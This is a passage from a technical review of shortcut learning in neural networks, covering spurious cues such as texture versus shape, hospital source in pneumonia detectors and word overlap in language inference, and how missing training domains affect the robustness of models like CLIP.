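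Starvation can also be useful when the strongest feature stays reliable in testing, because a network that never learns the weaker ones has fewer ways to overfit.

### Geometric and statistical skew

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether models would still rely on a spurious cue when neither noise nor complexity gave them a reason to. In their tasks, the intended feature always predicts the correct label, a linear boundary is enough to use it, and the cue is right only some of the time.

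Their simplest case has four kinds of picture, cows and camels each on grass or sand, and represents each picture by one number for the animal and one for the ground. They considered the max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Logistic regression approaches this classifier if training runs for long enough. In this case, the classifier ignores the ground completely, however strongly animal and ground are correlated. The case therefore fails to reproduce what networks do with real pictures, and Li's model fails similarly when the intended feature is perfect.

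Nagarajan and colleagues found that part of the explanation lies in how real examples vary. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In datasets of digits and photographs, the weights needed to do this with the intended features grew with the number of examples. The researchers did not prove why, but suspect that larger datasets include more of the difficult cases. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by also using a spurious cue. If most cows appear on grass and most camels on sand, a modest weight on the ground helps most examples reach the required score, and the classifier has to rely fully on body shape only for the few animals on the other background.

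This difference in cost is a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by intended features, divided by the size needed to classify everything that way. With the cue coded as +1 or −1, the weight $w$ on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the minority is small and $r$ is 0.04, the weight on the ground is at least 0.6. Moving a cow that scores exactly 1 on grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so the score becomes negative and the answer becomes "camel". If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11, and the same move lowers the score only slightly.

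These bounds apply to linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw similar failures in a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. In one experiment they tinted pictures of cats and dogs bluish or greenish, regardless of the animal. About 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish. On a test set of only greenish pictures, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

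This failure can fairly be described as both a coverage gap and shortcut learning. Greenish pictures were very rare in training and colour did not predict the label, which suggests a coverage gap. But Nagarajan and colleagues also identified a spurious cue that a person would not notice. A bluish picture holds most of the image in the blue channel and a faint copy in the green one. Subtracting green from blue leaves a normal image of the animal, so a network can classify bluish pictures from this difference. In a greenish picture, the same subtraction gives a negative, with light and dark reversed, so what the network learned from the difference misleads it. Very few training pictures contradicted this cue, because greenish ones were so rare. The loss shrank when the researchers made 10% of the training pictures greenish, which fits either explanation.

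The other ingredient is time. Even where the max-margin classifier ignores the ground, training may stop long before reaching it. Suppose a share $m$ of the animals stand on their usual ground, and let $t$ be the amount of training. For the four-point case, with a loss that behaves much like cross-entropy, Nagarajan and colleagues derive the weights exactly:

$$w_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2mt) + \ln(1+2(1-m)t)\right]$$

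$$w_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2mt) - \ln(1+2(1-m)t)\right]$$

When 90% of the animals are on their usual ground, the weight on the ground is 70% of the weight on shape at $t = 1$, 26% at $t = 100$, 13% at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 8% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The ratio falls because the weight on the ground levels off at about 1.1 while the weight on shape keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The first updates teach the classifier the correlation because most of the animals are on their usual ground, and by the time it gets nearly everything right, the updates are too small to undo this quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew.

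In the four-point case the classifier still makes no errors, because shape always has the larger weight. It can make errors if the ground is more vivid in the test pictures than in the training pictures. At $t = 100$, the ground would have to be almost four times as vivid as in training to outweigh the animal's shape.

To test whether statistical skew affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data without geometric skew. They made two copies of each picture, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Exact duplicates cannot change the max-margin boundary, so this added no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, for both digits and small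 photographs.

### Larger models and small groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a network larger can worsen its performance on minority groups, even though a larger network has more room to learn the cue, the intended feature and the exceptions. They measured worst-group error, the error rate on the combination of label and cue that the model handles worst.

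For the CelebA portraits, where hair colour is the label and gender the cue, they trained networks of the same depth with widths from 1 to 96. For the waterbirds and landbirds, they trained a classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of a fixed pretrained network's outputs. In both cases they gave the rare groups extra weight during training so that every group counted equally, a common remedy for shortcuts.

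| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network (width 1) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks large enough to fit all training examples | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models large enough to fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who watched only the average would have chosen the larger models.

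Sagawa and colleagues found that plain ERM gave high worst-group error at every model size. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise found that an ordinarily trained network classified 94.6% of CelebA portraits correctly, but only 40.4% of those in the worst group. Blond men, the rarest group, make up 0.85% of the training portraits. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, increasing model size cancelled the benefit of giving rare groups extra weight in training. A small model cannot fit every example, so the extra weight forces it to find features that work for the rare groups. A model large enough to fit every example brings both the weighted and unweighted training errors to zero. Sagawa and colleagues show that, in the linear case, training with or without the extra weight then leads to the same max-margin classifier.

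They argue that the classifier uses the cue because doing so leaves fewer examples to memorise, meaning to fit using accidental details that don't help with new pictures. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the cue is almost noise-free but contradicts the label in 10% of them, so a model that relies on it must memorise about 300. The intended feature tends to indicate the correct label in every group, but it is noisy. Even the best rule based on it alone gets about 16% of examples wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorise. Large models used the cue, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

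When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, a model relying on the cue would have had to memorise 1,500 examples. Large models then had lower worst-group error than small ones. When the cue was replaced with noise, increasing model size also no longer did harm. Both results support the explanation, at least for models as simple as those in the simulation.

### How data collection creates cues

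In all these experiments, someone put the cue into the data or chose a dataset known to contain one. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how cues can also arise unintentionally. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings combined from separately gathered sub-datasets. In a simulated kitchen task, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different sub-dataset than the spoon task.

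Xing and colleagues used pretrained networks to measure how varied the recordings are. Each sub-dataset is much less varied than common image collections, because it is hard to keep changing the scene and the camera position around a robot. The sub-datasets also overlap very little, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurring in more than one. Xing and colleagues argue that a shortage of data cannot explain the policies' poor generalisation, since vision-language models often generalise well from fewer images. But the number of recordings is a poor measure of coverage, and by their own measurements these recordings vary little.

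The cue comes from pooling. Suppose one laboratory films cups from the left and another films bowls from the right. Within each laboratory's data the camera position has nothing to do with the task, but in the combined data it reveals which object to pick up. Xing and colleagues measure the link by normalised mutual information, the 0-to-1 scale that Yang and colleagues use for spurious correlations. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no objects or viewpoints, it equals

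$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of objects and of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, measured in bits. With one object and one viewpoint in each, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the result is 1/3. Variety dilutes the link without removing it. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, which narrows the possible objects from eight to four.

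Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets that drops to zero once both contain the same objects and viewpoints. This bound cannot hold in general, because it ignores how often each value occurs. Suppose that in one sub-dataset 90% of recordings show a cup and 90% come from the left camera, that both figures are 10% in the other, and that object and camera are independent within each. Each sub-dataset contains every combination, so the bound is zero, but in the pooled data 82% of the recordings from the left camera show a cup. Overlap adds the combinations that are missing under a perfect correlation, but a strong correlation can remain.

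Simulation experiments by Xing and colleagues support the broader claim that variety and overlap weaken shortcuts. They trained three kinds of policy on two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own starting positions for a bowl, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When the two ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, the policies went to the position paired with that camera angle in training and never succeeded. Even π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets, failed in this way. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this behaviour, and the policies began to succeed.

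More variety did not always help. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint. One policy's success rate fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

Xing and colleagues also trained π0 on a real robot arm with two bags on the table. In every recording from the left camera the arm moved one bag, and in every recording from the right camera it moved the other. When the instruction and the camera no longer matched as they had in training, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters gave it a shortcut score, measuring its tendency to do the task associated with the camera, of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the team added recordings of a third object filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0.

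Each condition had only ten trials, and some of the improvement may have come from having more demonstrations. But the added recordings demonstrated only a new task, so the training data still lacked the pairings of task and camera used in the test. The robot still succeeded in most trials once the camera no longer determined the task.

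## Experiments that exposed spurious cues in classifiers

To find a spurious cue that nobody planted, an investigator has to guess what it is, show that the classifier's predictions depend on it, and rule out the simpler explanation that the classifier failed because the test inputs were unlike anything in its training data.

### Texture against shape

People recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks, which classify images by scanning them with small filters, did the same. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four networks trained on ImageNet with silhouettes and edge drawings to isolate shape. The networks did much worse than people. But they had learned from photographs, so a coverage gap could explain this result just as well as neglect of shape. Geirhos and colleagues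 therefore designed a test with more natural-looking images.

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give objects of one class the texture of another. A ResNet-50 network gave its highest score, 64%, to "Indian elephant" when shown a cat with an elephant's skin. The full test has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from objects and textures that all four tested networks had recognised separately. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

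Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Since its architecture was unchanged, that alone cannot have caused the preference for texture. Another network, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, put the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of stylised ones. Small patches are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, and ordinary training does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

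Testing each ResNet-50 on the other's kind of picture also helps to distinguish a shortcut from a coverage gap. By the same top-five measure, the network trained on ordinary pictures scored 92.9% on ordinary pictures but 16.4% on stylised ones. The network trained on stylised pictures scored 79.0% on stylised pictures and 82.6% on ordinary ones. Each was tested on a kind of picture missing from its ImageNet training, but only the first did badly. Reliance on texture explains this difference, which unfamiliarity alone does not.

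### Preference is not reliance

A forced choice between two cues shows which one has more influence when they conflict, but not how well a network would perform if one were missing. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and an elephant's skin contributes three points to "elephant" while a cat's outline contributes two points to "cat". The network will always classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. But if someone removes the fur texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, the outline still contributes two points to "cat" and nothing favours another answer, so the network can still recognise the cat.

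In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this distinction and raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiments. First, the texture also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as contours. Second, it fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens the evidence for the texture's class. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the texture from the background raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did, although the shapes had not changed.

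Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time in 800 ordinary pictures and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

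| Share of original accuracy retained | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance. A network that used only texture should have handled shuffled tiles better, since the texture inside each tile was intact.

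The comparison between 28% and 80% is less secure because the two treatments were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the original texture by their measure, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have revealed more reliance on texture. Shuffling tiles also creates hard edges that ordinary photographs lack, a problem the cue-conflict images were meant to avoid. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete suppression and these artefacts. They add that some pretrained networks may have been trained on similar distortions, so part of the apparent benefit of modern training could come from better coverage.

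The newest re-examination finds fault with how the original test was scored. The usual shape score is

$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where each $n$ counts the answers that match that cue. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out, a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also ignores answers that match neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the top answer matched the shape for an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%. They propose separate pictures for the two cues, using classes that people and networks can both recognise. On these, the networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

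The dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a repeated pattern of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, so some of what they called texture is local shape in Burgert and colleagues' terms. Both sets of results suggest that older networks depended on local detail much more than people do. Whether that makes local detail a spurious cue depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and texture may be what distinguishes a field from a residential area.

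### Heat maps and hidden tags

Suppressing shape or texture requires an investigator to think of the cue in advance. Nobody had thought of the source tag on the horse pictures before Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by its contribution to the classifier's answer. They used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. It ends with a relevance value $R_p$ for each input value $p$, and these values add up to the original score $f(\mathbf{x})$:

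$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

For some horse pictures, most of the relevance lay in the lower left corner, where the tag was. The heat map for the deep network trained on the same data highlighted the horse and rider.

Reading thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. For the classifier that used the tag, this produced four groups of horse pictures. The maps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, one group in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The grouping also revealed a cue used by the deep network that the researchers had missed when reading its maps by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures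 was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its predictions.

A heat map by itself is weak evidence of a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it did not predict the label. The third had no watermarks. Five heat-map methods, including two forms of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark in test pictures regardless of which version the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area, while its link with the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output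 of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The networks' accuracy, unlike the maps, did depend on the training data. Clark and colleagues measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On test pictures where half the cats and half the dogs had the watermark, networks trained on the same mixture scored 0.886. Those trained without watermarks scored 0.871, and those trained with the misleading link scored 0.790. An unfamiliar watermark lowered the AUC by about 0.015, while a misleading one lowered it by about 0.096. The training data with the misleading link included cats and dogs both with and without watermarks, so no combination in the test was new to those networks.

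Lapuschkin and colleagues' evidence for a shortcut is therefore the experiment in which they cut out the tag and pasted it onto a car; the heat map suggested where to cut. The same caution applies to later work on models that learn without labels for a particular task. Developers often build classifiers on top of these models, so one flaw can affect many applications. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended relevance propagation to show which parts of two pictures make a model treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on both scans.

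A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP averaged 88.6% accuracy across the two classes. On scans from one online collection, it averaged 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors to PubMedCLIP's use of text, but the classifier's training data contained another cue. All 272 positive scans came from the online collection, compared with 168 of the 2,720 negative scans. Recognising the collection would therefore have helped in training, regardless of what PubMedCLIP had learned.

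Kauffmann and colleagues' test on trucks isolates the suspected cue better because they changed it directly. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP was developed, relied on a printed logo when comparing garbage trucks. When the researchers added a logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. An ordinary supervised network fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%, so the logo cannot have hidden much of the trucks. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy with the logos was 85.0%.

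Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such cues come more from the training method than from the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words printed in the pictures help it do this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, barely reacted to the logos. But CLIP also learned from different data, pictures and text collected from the internet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

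One of their examples fits a coverage gap as well as it fits shortcut learning. A program for spotting defective products missed 4% of defects, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. The program had relied on fine detail that the new method smooths away, but it had also never been trained on smoothed pictures. Blurring all pictures before they reached the program almost eliminated the increase in missed defects. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because blurring removes both the fine detail and the unfamiliarity.

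### The pneumonia detector

The best-known case of an unintended cue comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a pneumonia detector on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

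The hospital was a strong cue for pneumonia. Labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and only 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it correctly classified 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped but were not essential. In a sample of NIH scans, almost three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

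Zech and colleagues' detector still scored 0.805 on scans from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on scans from NIH alone. Knowing the hospital cannot help to rank scans that all come from the same one, so these results do not support the statement by Geirhos and colleagues, in their 2020 article on shortcut learning, that the detector predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Detectors trained at each hospital alone did about as well, with 0.802 and 0.750. The Indiana score of 0.815 is no lower than any of these. Most of the fall from 0.931 therefore seems to be the loss of an advantage that existed only because the first test mixed two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

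Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
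| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 1%, Mount Sinai 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| NIH 0.1%, Mount Sinai 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the source of a scan no longer predicted pneumonia. The drop in Indiana almost disappeared, even though the new hospital's scanners and patients were just as unfamiliar to this detector as to the others. In the last row, the most extreme case, the drop is 0.258. The cue's advantage at the familiar hospitals accounts for 0.160 of this, and its harm to performance in Indiana, compared with the balanced detector, accounts for 0.091. The remaining 0.007 comes from the change of hospital itself.

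This division is rough because the Indiana data included only 39 scans with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced detector's score on that data is 0.645 to 0.819, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of unfamiliarity.

The detectors trained at a single hospital provide some evidence of such an effect, since they could not have learned to use differences between hospitals. On Mount Sinai scans, the detector trained at NIH scored 0.695, compared with 0.802 for the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH scans, the detector trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717, compared with 0.750 for the one trained at NIH. Unfamiliar scanners and patients may explain these gaps, but so may differences in labelling, because possible pneumonia was more readily labelled positive at Mount Sinai. The detectors may also have used cues within a hospital. A network could tell without error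 whether a portable Mount Sinai scan came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Word overlap in language inference

Text classifiers can also use shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. This rule correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors".

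The overlap rule, which predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, does well on MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 examples. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation such as "not" and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

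Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates. In every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but only half of the premises imply their hypotheses. Some pairs target narrower versions of the rule, such as the assumption that a premise implies any unbroken run of words within it. When an example depended on the grammar of a particular verb, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training data, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain failures.

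"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models that had scored well on MNLI on a new dataset, HANS, which asks whether one sentence implies another that reuses its words. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was "yes". When it was "no", they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why nearly all the models' errors were wrong "yes" answers.

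Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so the test cannot distinguish a model that answers "yes" because of the overlap from one that answers "yes" to any short, artificial sentence. An earlier experiment by Naik and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. It added the phrase "and true is true" to hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer, and also found evidence that models used overlap.

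McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had simply memorised the templates, the researchers also left some templates out of training. BERT still handled several of these, which suggests that it relied less on the general rule than before. But when its training included only passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passive sentences that did, apparently because it had learned another shortcut from the new data.

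Models trained in the ordinary way still have the original weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model trained this way scores 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS overall, but 9.5% on HANS's word-overlap pairs where the correct answer is "no". Researchers have also used HANS to test large language models, as in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024).

### Errors that follow the cue

If a coverage gap causes a failure, errors should become more common as inputs become less familiar, but the gap does not determine which wrong answer the classifier gives. If a shortcut causes the failure, the classifier should give the answer the cue indicates, even on familiar inputs, and should be right whenever the cue is. The language models fit the second pattern closely, since they answered "yes" in both halves of HANS, where the words were familiar. The horse classifier's answer to the tagged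 car does too.

The evidence for the pneumonia detector comes from changing its training data rather than individual scans. The performance drop in Indiana grew when the hospital became a better predictor of disease in that data, although the Indiana scans stayed the same. The cue-conflict images fit the pattern least well. Networks classify them by texture more often than by shape, but a cat with an elephant's skin is an unfamiliar kind of input, and when the networks' answers are unrestricted, most match neither animal.

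## How missing examples cause failure

A network trained only on photographs still produces an answer when given a line drawing of a cow. That answer depends on how engineers built the network and how the training algorithm adjusted it.

### Why the data leave the answer open

Training reduces a network's average error on its training examples. With enough examples, that average approaches

$$R(f) = \int p(x)\,\ell(f(x), y(x))\,dx,$$

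where $f$ is the network's rule, $p(x)$ is how often the source produces the input $x$, $y(x)$ is the right label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong one. If $p(x)$ is zero throughout some region, the rule can give any answers there without changing $R(f)$. Two rules that agree on everything the source produces, and disagree everywhere else, have the same training error, however many examples the source provides.

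Suppose again that all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The training data then include only two of the four combinations of animal and ground. Each of the two missing combinations could be labeled "cow" or "camel", so 2² = 4 rules make no training errors. One rule follows the animal and one follows the ground. The other two label both missing combinations "cow" or both "camel". With 20 missing combinations, more than a million rules would fit the training data equally well.

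Something other than the data has to choose among these rules. A model with a single adjustable weight shows how. Suppose every training input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the right output is $x$ itself, and the model computes

$$h(x) = x + a\,\max(0,\, x - 1).$$

The second term has the same form as a common neural network unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The term is zero for every training input, so $a$ has no effect on the training error. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight according to its effect on the error, so $a$ keeps its random starting value. At $x = 3$ the output is $3 + 2a$, which is 3 if $a$ started at 0 and 1 if $a$ started at −1.

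At $x = 3$, an architecture without the second term would always output 3. An optimiser that also shrinks every weight a little at each step would give the same output, because it would drive $a$ to zero. Both choices look like successful generalisation if the right output is 3 and are wrong if it is 1, but the training data are the same in either case.

Real networks are rarely this unconstrained outside their training data. Most of their weights affect outputs for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so part of what a network learns from photographs carries over to drawings. How much carries over depends on which examples are missing from the training data.

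### Missing domains

A long dispute about missing domains concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP can classify pictures without being trained for the specific task. It converts the picture and a set of phrases, such as "a photo of a cow", into lists of numbers and picks the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's. It did far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet on sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles, which researchers regarded as out-of-distribution.

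Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the harder tests as well, so they had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)).$$

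Here $\beta$ is the expected score on the new test for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet classifiers typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP lost about 6. So if both scored 75% on ImageNet, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 would be 69 − 63 = 6 points.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in at least five ways that might explain its gain in robustness: the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and a training objective that matches images with captions. Earlier studies had ruled out size by showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

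To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets fell along the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Trying more than a hundred variations of the test phrases and applying several matching objectives to ImageNet pictures also gave no real gain.

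Changing the pictures did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then trained it further on the 11% whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the harder tests. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy.

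This is good evidence that the training pictures matter most, but it doesn't show why. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on sketches. Or the training set might contain sketches, in which case the tests were not out-of-distribution for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of the second explanation. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures similar in size to CLIP's own training set. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a copy in the training set and 35% of those with no close match.

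The researchers then removed the advantage. They started with a version of LAION thinned to 200 million pictures, plus ImageNet's own. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left the training set no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet alone would be expected to score about 14%, judging by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

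Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's success. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted that they had not removed all sketches from the training data. After they deleted a sketch of a dog for being too close to a test picture, sketches of other animals remained, and a network might combine what it learned from those with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

In the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole domain of renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics). They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest of the collection. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier deletion, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

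With strict settings that discarded anything doubtful, the classifiers produced one set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several contained pictures from the wrong domain. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures each:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
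|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
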